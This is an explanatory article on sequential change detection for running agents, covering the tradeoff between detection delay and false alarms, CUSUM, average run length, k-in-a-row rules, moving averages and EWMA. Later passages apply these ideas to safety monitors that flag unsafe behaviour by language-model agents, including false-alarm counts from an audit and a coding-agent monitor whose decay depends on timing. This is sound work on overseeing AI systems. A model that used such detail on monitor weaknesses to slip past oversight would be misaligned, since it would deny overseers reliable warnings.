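# Sequential change detection and the tradeoff between delay and false alarms in agents

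## What it means to detect a change while an agent runs

Sequential change detection, also called quickest change detection, is the branch of statistics concerned with detecting a change in a process while observations of it are still coming in. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), lists applications that include power networks, internet traffic, earthquakes and epidemics. An artificial agent, meaning a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action, is a process of the same kind. It can run for hundreds or thousands of steps, and the conditions it was trained for can stop holding at any of them. Because single observations are noisy, a detector that raises an alarm at the first odd one will often be wrong. Waiting for more observations reduces false alarms but delays detection.

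Sequential change detection began in factories. At Bell Telephone Laboratories, Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, set limits for the measured quality of goods, and a result outside them indicated a breakdown in the routine. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed tests in which the data determine when to stop collecting more. E. S. Page's CUSUM of 1954 added up evidence over successive measurements instead of testing each one alone, as Shewhart's charts did. In the 1960s, Albert Shiryaev and S. W. Roberts developed the procedures now named after them. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) note in *Quickest Change Detection* that Shewhart and Page wanted schemes that were easy to use and performed well. Proofs that some of these schemes are the best possible came later.

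### A lander whose physics change

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) trained a policy to land a simulated lunar craft using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent receives eight numbers: position, velocity, tilt, rate of rotation and whether each leg touches the ground. It then fires one of three engines or none. Both the reward and the policy are specific to one set of physical conditions.

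Each episode lasts up to 500 steps. From step 166, the experimenters multiply every movement of the craft by a constant larger than one to simulate an abrupt change in mass, friction or engine strength. The agent is not told about the change and keeps choosing actions with its old policy.

One of their detectors uses an ensemble of neural networks, fitted to thirty normal episodes, to predict the craft's next state from its current state and the action. The score is the squared distance between the actual next state and the closest of the sampled predictions. This distance is mostly small under normal physics and tends to be larger after the fault. It is not always larger, because the networks also make errors on normal steps, and the fault, which multiplies the craft's movement, has little effect when the craft is barely moving.

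A fault like this leaves time for detection because it degrades the agent's performance without wrecking the craft at once. In an earlier benchmark, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) changed the sensors or physics at a random moment in seven simulated environments. It left out faults that made the agent fail right away, because a crash is trivial to detect. The lander's average reward fell from 213.5 to between 81 and 186, depending on the fault.

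The same description applies to deployed language models. In Xie (2026), *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a step is one completed interaction, made up of a prompt, a response and any feedback. The score summarises a property such as calibration, refusal behaviour or the reliability of retrieved documents. The change might be a model update, a different population of users or an altered document collection.

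### The terms on one timeline

The steps of an episode are numbered in order. At each step, the detector computes a *score* x, which is higher when the step looks less like normal operation. The *change point* ν is the first step from which the scores follow a different distribution, and the detector is not given its value. The *alarm time* T is the first step at which the detector raises an alarm. T must be a stopping time, as probability theory calls it, which means that the decision to raise an alarm at a step can depend only on present and past scores. For example, the scores through step 190 must determine whether T equals 190.

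An alarm with T < ν is a *false alarm*. Otherwise the *detection delay* is T − ν. A *missed detection* is a change that raises no alarm before the episode ends, the change passes or the harm is done. For the lander, with ν = 166, the possibilities look like this:

| What happens | Outcome | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| First alarm at step 90 | False alarm | None |
| First alarm at step 166 | Detection at the change point | 0 steps |
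| First alarm at step 190 | Detection | 24 steps |
| Crash at step 180, first alarm at step 190 | Missed detection | None that counts |
| No alarm by the end | Missed detection | None |

The *average run length*, or ARL, is the expected number of steps to the first alarm when no change ever occurs, written E∞[T]. An ARL of 2,000 means that the first false alarm comes after 2,000 normal steps on average, though in a particular run it may come after 50. The ARL avoids a problem with stating the probability of a false alarm, which, as Veeravalli and Banerjee explain, has no definite value unless one also assigns probabilities to the possible change points. The longer the normal stretch before the change, the more chances there are for a false alarm.

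Published figures do not always follow these definitions, and the differences matter when one compares them:

- In Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, the change point is the last normal observation, so every delay comes out one step longer.
- "False alarm rate" usually means one divided by the ARL. For Danesh and Fern it is the fraction of normal steps on which the detector is in alarm, so one long spell of alarms counts many times over.
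- Mittag and colleagues measure delay to the first score above the threshold after step 166, whether or not the detector had already raised an alarm before it. They enter an undetected fault as a delay of 334 steps, the whole remainder of the episode.

The last convention combines late detections and missed faults in one average. A detector that catches half of the faults immediately and misses the other half gets a mean delay of 167 steps, the same as one that catches every fault after 167 steps. For an agent that can do damage within 50 steps, the first detector is far better.

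### Live detection and lasting changes

When the whole landing is on file, an investigator can try every step as the possible change point, compare the scores on either side and keep the step that fits best. Only accuracy matters in that case. The answer may explain a crash but comes too late to prevent it. In live, or online, detection, delay matters too. *Detecting Changes in Real-Time Data*, by Johnson, Moriarty and Peskir, builds on this distinction. At step 170, a live detector has five scores from the altered lander, while the investigator has more than three hundred.

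Researchers often test live detectors on recordings, as Mittag and colleagues do. This imitates a live run fairly as long as each score uses nothing from later in the recording. Their prediction score meets this condition because it needs only the state that follows the current action. Another of their detectors measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories drift apart over several later steps. A live version would have to wait for those steps, and the wait would count towards its detection delay.

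The other distinction is between a lasting change and a single odd state. A gust of wind, one corrupted sensor reading or a hard touchdown may produce a very high score on a lander whose physics have not changed. One wrong answer from a language model does not establish that its error rate has risen, and Xie treats changes of regime, rather than isolated errors, as the shifts worth an alarm. Some single events do deserve an immediate reaction, but a detector of lasting changes is the wrong tool for catching them.

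A lasting change may not be visible at every step. In one lander fault, the altered physics apply only on steps where the agent fires the main engine, so normal and abnormal scores alternate. In another, the fault grows over 200 steps and looks almost normal at first. The model with one change point and one new distribution simplifies both faults, but it still captures the main point that evidence about a lasting change is spread over many steps.

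### How much evidence one score carries

If the distribution of scores is known both before and after the change, the natural measure of evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the observed score is after the change than before. Its logarithm, the *log-likelihood ratio*, is positive when the score is evidence of a change and negative when it is evidence of normal operation. If the scores are independent, their log-likelihood ratios can be added to combine the evidence.

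A small Gaussian example makes this concrete. The scores are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and at the change point their mean rises from 0 to 1. The two densities are proportional to exp(−x²/2) and exp(−(x − 1)²/2), which gives

log-likelihood ratio of x = x²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = x − 0.5.

A score of 2 adds 1.5 because it is about 4.5 times as probable after the change as before. A score of 0.5 adds nothing, and a score of 0 subtracts 0.5, which is mild evidence against a change.

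The average contribution is −0.5 before the change and +0.5 after it. Xie and colleagues explain that, for any two different distributions, the log-likelihood ratio is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The average after the change is the *information per step*, or the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old, measured in nats when using natural logarithms. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ whose mean shifts by μ, Johnson and colleagues give it as μ²/2σ², which is 0.5 nats here. Because the shift is squared, reducing it from 1 to 0.1 cuts the information per step to a hundredth, or 0.005 nats.

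After the change, each score contributes half a nat of evidence on average, but the standard deviation is twice that, at 1 nat. About 31% of scores after the change lie below 0.5 and so count as evidence against it. The same share of normal scores counts as evidence for a change that has not happened. Ten scores from after the change add up to 5 nats on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2, so there is still a nearly 6% chance that their total favours normal operation.

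The Gaussian example is about as hard as detecting a moderate fault with a real detector, measured by how often a score from after the change exceeds a normal one. In the example, this happens 76% of the time. For the prediction score on the lander, Mittag and colleagues report 71% when the fault enlarges each movement by 30%, and 83% when it enlarges each movement by 60%.

Consecutive states of a lander resemble each other, so their scores are unlikely to be independent. The distribution of normal scores also shifts over time. For six of the eight detectors in the benchmark, scores tended to be higher later in a fault-free episode than earlier, which could cause a false alarm. After a real fault, the agent's reactions also take it into unfamiliar states, which changes the scores further. For language models, Xie therefore suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each score given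 everything that came before it.

### Why fast reaction and few false alarms conflict

In the Gaussian example, any score that can occur after the change can also occur before it, so no finite run of scores proves that a change has happened. A more sensitive rule never raises its alarm later than the original rule, and on some sequences of scores it raises it earlier. When one of those sequences comes from an altered agent, the delay is shorter. But normal operation occasionally produces the same sequences, and then the earlier alarm is false. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky write that the wish for speed makes one "trigger-happy". At the extremes, a rule that raises an alarm at the first step has no delay but is useless, as is a rule that never raises one.

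The simplest rule raises an alarm whenever one score exceeds a threshold. With the threshold at 2, a normal score exceeds it with probability 0.023, so the average run length (ARL) before a false alarm is 1/0.023, or about 44 steps. After the change, the probability is 0.16 and the average delay is about 5 steps. Raising the threshold to 3 makes false alarms 17 times rarer, with an ARL of about 740 steps, but it makes detection about eight times slower, with an average delay of 43 steps.

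Rules that accumulate evidence also trade delay against false alarms. Xie and colleagues plot one simulated run in which the mean rises by only 0.1, at step 500. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 raises its alarm 60 steps after the change. A threshold of 1 would speed up the reaction to the change, but it causes a false alarm at step 112. A single run only illustrates the tradeoff, and the 60-step delay looks lucky, since Veeravalli and Banerjee show a run of Shiryaev's procedure that takes around 500 steps to detect a change of the same size.

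Moving the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires a score that separates normal from altered operation more sharply, or a rule that makes better use of the scores. A better rule can help considerably. For example, five scores of 1.5 in a row never cross a threshold of 2, so the single-score rule raises no alarm. Together, however, they provide 5 nats of evidence for a change, meaning the sequence is about 150 times more probable under the changed conditions than under normal ones.

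## How small per-step alarm rates add up over an episode

A *single-step rule* decides whether to raise an alarm from the current score alone, with no memory of earlier steps. In the Gaussian example, a single-step rule that raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds 3 has a false alarm on about one normal step in 740. Over a full lander episode without a fault, this gives a 49% chance of at least one false alarm. With a threshold of 2, the chance is 98% over just the 165 normal steps before the fault.

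### The compounding formula

Let a be the *per-step false alarm rate*, the probability that one normal step triggers an alarm. A normal step then passes without an alarm with probability 1 − a. If the steps are independent, n of them in a row pass without an alarm with probability (1 − a)ⁿ. The *per-episode false alarm probability*, meaning the probability of at least one alarm in an episode without a change, is what remains:

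per-episode false alarm probability = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If each step has a small, independent probability a of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is close to 1 − exp(−na). If the detector keeps running after each alarm, the expected number of false alarms is na.

By the same reasoning, the first false alarm comes at step k with probability (1 − a)ᵏ⁻¹a, because the first k − 1 steps must pass without an alarm and step k must trigger one. This is the geometric distribution, and its mean, the ARL, is 1/a.

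| Per-step rate a | ARL | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 63% | 99.996% | Near certainty |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

To keep the per-episode false-alarm probability at 1% over 10,000 steps, the per-step alarm rate a has to be about one in a million. In the Gaussian example, this requires a threshold of about 4.75. After the change, a score exceeds that threshold about once every 11,400 steps, so the average delay is longer than the episode. If the change comes halfway through, the single-step rule misses it about 65% of the time.

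The same problem arises when an investigator searches a finished recording for a change. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, warns that a threshold suited to testing one date chosen in advance may allow too many errors when the investigator tests many dates and keeps the most striking result.

### False alarms come in clusters

The formula assumes independent steps, but a lander that tilts in an unusual, harmless way stays tilted for several steps, and its scores may stay high throughout. A detector that combines several scores adds more dependence, because the sum of the last ten scores shares nine scores with the previous step's sum. Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, call this correlation between successive detection statistics significant and say the analysis must account for it explicitly.

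In a simple model, an episode of 1,000 normal steps consists of blocks of equal length. Each block independently has a probability of 0.01 that all its steps trigger alarms; otherwise, none do. Whatever the block length, the per-step alarm rate is 0.01 and the expected number of steps with an alarm is 10.

| Steps per block | Episodes with at least one false alarm | Average alarms in an affected episode |
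|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent steps) | 99.996% | 10 |
| 10 | 63% | 16 |
| 100 | 9.6% | 105 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 |

When false alarms cluster, the same number of them falls on fewer episodes. If they come in blocks of ten, more than a third of episodes have none, although the formula that assumes independent steps predicts at least one in practically every episode.

By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. The per-episode false alarm probability is therefore at most a × n. If the rate varies from step to step, the bound is the sum of the per-step rates. This matters for the lander, whose scores often rose late in fault-free episodes, so a rate measured on early steps would be too low.

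For a = 0.01 and n = 1,000, the union bound is 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound is much better at the low rates that a strict budget requires. For a rate of one in a million over 10,000 steps, it gives 1%, while the independent formula gives 0.995%. Both can still be far too cautious when alarms cluster. If alarms come in blocks of ten, a per-step rate of one in 100,000 would meet the 1% budget, about ten times the rate that either formula permits. A developer who ignores the clusters sets the threshold too high and detects real changes later than necessary. Setting the threshold on whole fault-free episodes avoids this, because the developer directly counts the episodes that contain an alarm.

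### Rates per step, per episode and per fleet

A claim of "1% false alarms" means little without a unit. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 agents and that each completes 20 episodes of 500 steps a day. The fleet then takes 10 million steps a day. If none of the agents has changed and the steps are independent, the possible readings differ enormously:

| What the 1% refers to | Per-step rate | False alarms across the fleet |
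|---|---|---|
| Each step | 1 in 100 | 100,000 a day |
| Each episode | About 1 in 50,000 | About 200 a day |
| The whole fleet over one day | About 1 in a billion | About 1 every 100 days |

A small team could perhaps check 200 alarms a day, but nobody could check 100,000.

Alarms can also cluster across a fleet. If many agents read the same faulty data source, they may all raise alarms in the same hour. The daily average stays the same, but the people who handle the alarms get long quiet periods and then many alarms at once.

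The right measure depends on what happens after an alarm. If the first alarm ends the episode, each false alarm wastes one episode, and the per-episode probability is the right measure. If a person checks the agent and restarts the detector, every alarm takes time, and the number of alarms matters more. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky treat repeated restarts as a separate problem, suited to surveillance in which fast detection is worth many false alarms. In their model, the detector restarts from scratch after each alarm, and the ARL becomes the average time between consecutive false alarms.

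The 1% could also mean that 1% of the *alarms* are false. This figure depends on how often real changes occur as well as on the detector, and it can be very different from all of the rates in the table.

### What the average run length hides

Kenett and Pollak write in *On assessing the performance of sequential procedures for detecting a change* that work on statistical process control has focused mostly on the average run length (ARL). But the time to the first false alarm varies widely around this average.

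A detector with an ARL of 2,000 steps and geometric run lengths has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm within the first 103 fault-free steps. The median time to the first false alarm is 1,386 steps, and about 63% of first false alarms come by step 2,000. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of runs last very long. In a fault-free episode of 500 steps, a quarter of the ARL, the chance of a false alarm is 22%. Reducing it to 1% requires an ARL of about 50,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the episode.

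This conversion from an ARL to a probability works only if the run lengths are close to geometric, or exponential, the continuous version. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky cite a 2009 proof by Pollak and Tartakovsky that, for independent observations, the run lengths of the most popular procedures approach an exponential distribution as the ARL grows. They add that this need not hold for dependent observations, which may require other measures.

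When steps are dependent, the ARL also need not equal one divided by the per-step alarm rate. In the model with blocks of ten, alarms occur on 1% of normal steps, so the ARL would be 100 steps if the steps were independent. It is instead 991, because an average of 99 quiet blocks come before the first block with alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee define the false alarm rate as one divided by the ARL, which here is about 0.1%, a tenth of the share of steps in alarm. Han and Tsung (2009), in *Run Length Properties of the CUSUM and EWMA Schemes*, derived ARL expressions for CUSUM and exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) charts when the process is autocorrelated, meaning that successive observations resemble each other.

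In 2008 the statistician Yajun Mei questioned whether the average run length (ARL) to false alarm is always informative. He showed that when normal operation is a mixture of several distributions, a detector can have an infinite ARL even though it detects changes after a finite average delay.

Averaging the ARL over different deployments can hide frequent false alarms. Suppose nine out of ten deployments of an agent are in noisy surroundings, where the detector has an ARL of 100 steps, and the tenth is in quiet surroundings, where the ARL is 100,000. The steps within each deployment are independent. The overall ARL is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 100,000, or 10,090 steps. If run lengths were geometric with that mean, about 5% of 500-step episodes would have a false alarm. The actual figure is about 89%, because nearly every episode in noisy surroundings has one. If normal scores in the quiet deployments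 could never cross the threshold, the overall ARL would be infinite, but the noisy deployments would have just as many false alarms.

Agents that work in many settings probably resemble this mixture more than a single production line does. A language model agent may produce steady scores on routine tasks and erratic ones on unfamiliar tasks. An ARL averaged over both kinds of task is a poor estimate of the ARL for either one.

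### Bounding false alarms in every window

Mei proposed replacing the ARL with a quantity he called the expected false alarm rate. *Discussion on "Is average run length to false alarm always an informative criterion?"* (2008), a published reply, supported what it called his "attack" on the ARL but argued instead for a limit on false alarms that is local in time, because detection happens locally in time.

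A local limit of this kind caps the false alarm probability in any window of fixed length. Polunchenko and Tartakovsky attribute it to papers that Tartakovsky published in 2005 and 2008. For windows of m steps and a cap α, it requires that

P∞(k < T ≤ k + m | T > k) ≤ α for every k ≥ 0,

where T is the alarm time and P∞ is the probability when no change ever occurs. In words, if the detector has raised no alarm by step k, the chance that it raises a false one in the next m steps is at most α. The condition that no alarm has come yet is important. Without it, late windows would look safe simply because most runs had already had their first false alarm.

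Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2022), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, proved that this limit is stricter than a limit on the ARL. Any detector that meets a cap of α on every window of m steps has an ARL of at least 1 + m(1/α − 1). For example, a cap of 5% on every window of 500 steps guarantees an ARL of at least 9,501 steps.

A long ARL does not guarantee a low false alarm probability in every window, as their counterexample shows. A detector that never raises an alarm in its first 2,000 steps and then raises one with probability one half at each step has an ARL of 2,002 steps. But after step 2,000, the probability of a false alarm within the next ten steps is 99.9%. The cap on the false alarm probability in each window rules out this detector. It would also rule out the one in the mixture example, which has an 89% probability of a false alarm in its first 500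 steps.

If an agent's episodes have a fixed length, m can equal that length, and the false alarm probability in the first window is then the probability per episode. For an agent that runs without interruption, m could be the time between two inspections. *Practical properties of the CUSUM process* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Its thresholds cap the probability of a false alarm in a sequence of limited length, and for unbounded sequences it refers to thresholds that control the ARL.

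*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods which control the false alarm rate, a stricter limit than the ARL, often detect changes later. For independent scores from a single normal distribution, it matters little whether the limit is set on the ARL or on the probability of a false alarm within a window, because either figure approximately determines the other. The choice matters more when normal conditions vary or scores depend on each other, but the probability for a window is also hardest to calculate in those cases.

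### When real changes are rare

Even a low per-episode false alarm probability can leave most alarms false. Suppose that a change occurs in 1 of 1,000 episodes, that the detector catches 90% of changes, and that it raises a false alarm in 5% of the episodes without a change. Among 100,000 episodes:

- 100 contain a change, and the detector catches 90 of them.
- 99,900 contain no change, and 4,995 of those have a false alarm.

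Of the 5,085 episodes with an alarm, 90, or about one in 57, contain a change that the detector caught. If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, finding one real change takes more than nine hours on average.

Even perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are true to only 2.0%. For half of the alarms to be true, the per-episode false alarm probability would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%. In a 500-step episode with independent steps, that is a per-step rate of about one in 550,000.

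*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) provides real counts for comparison. The paper examines alarms from safety monitors, which are models that read the record of a language model agent's actions and flag unsafe behaviour. The records came from public benchmarks with known safety labels, so a false alarm here is an alarm on a safe record.

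| Benchmark | Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Two monitors | 4,054 | 638 | 15.7% |

In the first four settings, which make up the main test, 239 of 510 alarms (47%) were false, compared with 98% for the detector in the worked example. The share of false alarms depends heavily on how many of the records are unsafe, so this gap does not by itself show that the monitors are better. The detector in the example would match the 47% if changes occurred in about 6% of episodes instead of 0.1%, and the 15.7% on Agent-SafetyBench if they occurred in about 23%. In ordinary use, where unsafe behaviour may be much rarer than in a safety benchmark, the same monitors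 could produce a much larger share of false alarms.

Yan and colleagues call their range of 39.4% to 57.9% a "high false-positive rate", but it is the share of alarms that were false. A false-positive rate usually means the share of *safe* records that trigger an alarm, and calculating it would require knowing how many safe records passed. Each alarm also applies to a whole record, so the counts give neither a per-step rate nor a detection delay. They are evidence that false alarms burden reviewers, but they do not test the compounding formula.

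In this audit, raising the threshold on the monitors' scores would have discarded true alarms almost as readily as false ones. Yan and colleagues sorted the 510 alarms by those scores and took the 27 that looked least risky. Only 12 were false alarms, about as many as a random choice would give. A ranking method that Yan and colleagues trained partly on a small set of records known to be safe found almost 23 false alarms on average in the same number of picks.

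## Persistence rules, windows and moving averages

A detector can also reduce false alarms through *temporal aggregation*, which means combining the scores of several steps before raising an alarm. The simplest versions need only a counter or a running average.

### Several suspicious steps in a row

A k-in-a-row rule flags each step whose score exceeds a threshold and raises an alarm after k consecutive flags. Any step without a flag resets the count to zero. Process engineers call this rule a delay-timer. Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011) modelled it in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems* as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current state, here the count.

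Suppose that each step gets a flag with probability p, independently of the others, and let W(k) be the average number of steps until k flags in a row. The detector first needs k − 1 in a row, which takes W(k − 1) steps on average. The next step completes the run with probability p. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. Therefore

W(k) = W(k − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × W(k), or W(k) = (W(k − 1) + 1)/p.

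If a detector flags 1% of normal steps, the average run length (ARL) to a false alarm is 100 steps when a single flag raises the alarm, 10,100 when two in a row are required, and 1,010,100 when three are required. If the detector flags half of the steps after a change, requiring three flags in a row instead of one raises the mean wait from 2 steps to 14, counting the step with the alarm.

In the Gaussian example, a single-step rule with an ARL of a million takes about 11,400 steps to detect the change. A rule that requires three consecutive values above 2.33 has the same ARL but takes about 1,400 steps. If the change comes halfway through an episode of 10,000 steps, switching from the first rule to the second lowers the chance of missing it from about 65% to 3%.

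Antzoulakos and Rakitzis (2010), in *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications*, compared many such rules at equal ARL. They set each rule's threshold so that the ARL was 370.4 steps, for independent normal scores with standard deviation 1 and shifts in either direction. The table gives the average number of steps to an alarm after a shift of each size:

| Rule | Threshold | Shift of 0.2 | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 | Shift of 3 |
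|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | ±3 | 308 | 43.9 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 2 in a row | ±1.78 | 277 | 25.8 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 3 in a row | ±1.2 | 259 | 21.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 5 in a row | ±0.57 | 241 | 19.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 3 of the last 4 | ±1.39 | 249 | 18.6 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

The lower thresholds explain the gain on small shifts. With limits of ±1.2, about 23% of normal scores lie outside, but three in a row on the same side are rare. On large shifts the single-step rule is faster, because a rule that needs five flags takes at least five steps to raise an alarm, which is too long if an agent can do damage in two.

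The last row is a k-of-n rule, which raises an alarm when at least k of the last n steps are flagged. The flagged steps don't have to be consecutive, so this rule would help with the lander fault that acts only on steps where the main engine fires. If abnormal and normal scores alternate, a three-of-five rule can raise an alarm even though a rule that requires three flags in a row may never do so.

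Adding such a rule to an existing single-step rule, instead of replacing it, causes more false alarms. Antzoulakos and Rakitzis give the example of the Western Electric rules, a set of run rules from a 1956 factory handbook. Adding them to a chart with limits of ±3 reduces the ARL from 370 steps to about 95.

### When false flags persist

The ARL of a million holds only if steps are independent. Suppose the detector still flags 1% of normal steps, but each false flag persists to the next step with probability 0.5. False flags then come in runs, a new run starts about once every 200 steps, and one run in four reaches a length of three. The ARL of the three-in-a-row rule is then about 800 steps. The single-step rule has an ARL of about 200 on the same scores, so requiring three flags in a row multiplies the ARL by four instead of ten thousand. In a fault-free episode of 500 steps, the probability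 of a false alarm is about 46%, compared with 0.05% for independent steps.

Raising k is a poor remedy because each additional flag required only doubles the ARL. An ARL of a million would require 14 flags in a row. If the detector flags half of the steps after a change, independently, a run of 14 takes nearly 33,000 steps on average to occur.

A similar problem arose on the real production line in *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025), where the measurements are autocorrelated. If the averages of successive small samples were independent and normal, one in 370 would fall outside the usual limits, and two given successive averages would both do so with a probability of about 7 in a million. At 30 samples an hour, such a pair would occur about once every six months of continuous production. Pairs of successive averages beyond the same limit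 occurred anyway, and standard control charts would have stopped the line far more often than the factory's own rules did. Some of the pairs may have come from real faults, but the calculation for independent samples clearly did not predict how often the line would stop.

### Averaging over a window

A flag discards most of the information in a score, since a score just above the threshold counts as much as one far above it. A *moving average* uses the scores themselves. At each step it computes the mean of the last w scores and raises an alarm if the mean exceeds a threshold.

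If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of the mean of w scores is the standard deviation of a single score divided by √w. For example, if scores normally have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean of five scores has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the mean of five scores of 1.5 is 3.4 standard deviations above normal.

The right window depends on how large the change is and how long it lasts. Suppose that the mean score rises by δ for d steps. If the window is no longer than the change, the average rises by δ√w of its own standard deviations. If the window is longer, it always includes some normal scores as well, and the rise is only δd/√w. The table gives the expected peak of the average, in standard deviations:

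| Window | Rise of 1 for 10 steps | Lasting rise of 1 | Lasting rise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 10 steps | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.3 |
| 100 steps | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 steps | 0.3 | 32 | 3.2 |

A window of 100 scores is no better than a single score for detecting the ten-step change, because 90 normal scores dilute the ten abnormal ones. Even a window of 100 is too short for the lasting rise of 0.1.

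A long window also takes more time to detect changes that a shorter one would catch. With the threshold at four standard deviations of the average, a 25-step window needs about 20 steps to detect a rise of 1, and a 100-step window needs about 40.

Averages have two other weaknesses. First, one extreme score can look like a lasting change. A score of 25 raises a 25-step average by 1 for as long as it stays in the window, whereas a k-in-a-row rule would count it as one flag. Second, averaging reduces noise by less than a factor of √w when neighbouring scores are positively correlated. If the correlation is 0.9 between successive scores and fades geometrically with distance, averaging 50 scores reduces the noise only about as much as averaging three independent ones.

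### A robot monitor with a window of 50

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a window to detect failures in a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A technician steered the robot remotely. The main failure was a dropped cable.

Their detector uses a world model, a neural network that predicts the robot's next camera images and joint readings from recent ones and the robot's actions. They trained it only on successful runs. The score is the model's uncertainty about its prediction, which tends to be higher in situations unlike the training data.

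Ward and colleagues smooth the scores with a triangular filter over 50 samples that weights the most recent ones most heavily. If the weights rise linearly from the oldest sample to the newest, the latest 15 samples carry half the total weight, compared with the latest 25 in a plain average. The filter therefore responds sooner to a change than a plain 50-sample average, but it removes slightly less noise, about as much as a plain average over 38 samples.

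The detector then compares the highest smoothed score in each run with a threshold set on the highest scores of successful runs. This avoids the problem of correlated steps because the threshold applies to whole runs. The detector correctly classified an average of 87.9% of successful runs and 95.1% of failed runs across 32 random choices of the runs used to set the threshold.

Each evaluation used only seven successful runs and nine failures, so one false alarm changes the result for successful runs by 14 percentage points. Ward and colleagues report results for only one window length, so it is unclear how much the smoothing contributed. They also don't report detection delays. In one illustrated failure, the uncertainty rose quickly before the cable fell, but a peak after the fall would also have counted as a correct detection.

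### Exponentially weighted averages

A moving average gives a score full weight until it leaves the window, then none. An *exponentially weighted moving average*, or EWMA, reduces the weight gradually. It needs only the previous average z(t − 1) and the current score x(t):

z(t) = (1 − λ) × z(t − 1) + λ × x(t).

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A score from j steps ago has weight λ(1 − λ)ʲ in the current average. With λ = 1 the rule is a single-step rule, and a smaller λ gives older scores more influence.

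For independent scores with standard deviation 1, the standard deviation of the average settles at √(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.1 this is 0.23, the same as for a plain average over 19 steps. With λ = 0.3 it is 0.42. If the average starts at zero, five consecutive scores of 1.5 raise it to 0.45, 0.77, 0.99, 1.14 and 1.25, and the last value is 3.0 standard deviations above normal.

Choosing λ involves the same compromise as choosing a window length. A small λ suits small, lasting changes, but it responds slowly to large changes and dilutes short ones. A large λ responds faster but is worse at detecting small, lasting changes. A run of unusually low scores just before a change also delays detection, because the average has to climb back first.

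Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures*, trace the EWMA to S. W. Roberts in 1959. They cite calculations by Novikov and Ergashev in which even an optimised EWMA had a 23% longer expected delay than CUSUM when detecting a change in the mean of a Gaussian process. That is a modest loss for such a simple rule, but the figure applies only if the designer has chosen λ well, which requires some idea of the size of the change.

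### Memory in steps and memory in seconds

All the rules so far measure memory in steps. A window of 50 samples covers 0.8 seconds when the robot's cameras record 60 frames a second, but more than five seconds at nine samples a second. Adnan and colleagues could freely convert steps into time because industrial sensors usually produce readings at a constant rate.

Agents don't act at a constant rate. A language model agent may read a file in a second and then wait minutes for a person to approve its next action. If a monitor halves the weight of old evidence every 150 seconds, that fixed half-life spans about 100 actions when the agent acts every 1.5 seconds, but only 2.5 actions when it acts once a minute.

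*Bistable by Construction*, a June 2026 preprint by Modgil, examines a monitor that computes a "frustration" level for a coding agent. Certain events in the agent's record raise the level, and it decays towards 0.1 with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at every step where the level is at least 0.7. Modgil's preceding preprint, *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), had reported near-constant alarms from monitors of this kind on five runs. Modgil then discovered that the software had treated the time between actions as zero, so the level had never decayed.

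To find out what decay would do, Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of 25 to 59 actions on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The recordings did not include the times of the actions, so these intervals are simulated:

| Seconds between actions | Runs with any alarm | Runs in alarm on at least 90% of steps after the first alarm | Median steps in alarm per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 of 20 | 20 | 18 |
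| 1 | 20 of 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 5 | 19 of 20 | 17 | 16 |
| 15 | 14 of 20 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 5 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 1 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 or more | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |

The agent's actions were identical in every row. Only the pace differed, and it turned a nearly permanent alarm into silence.

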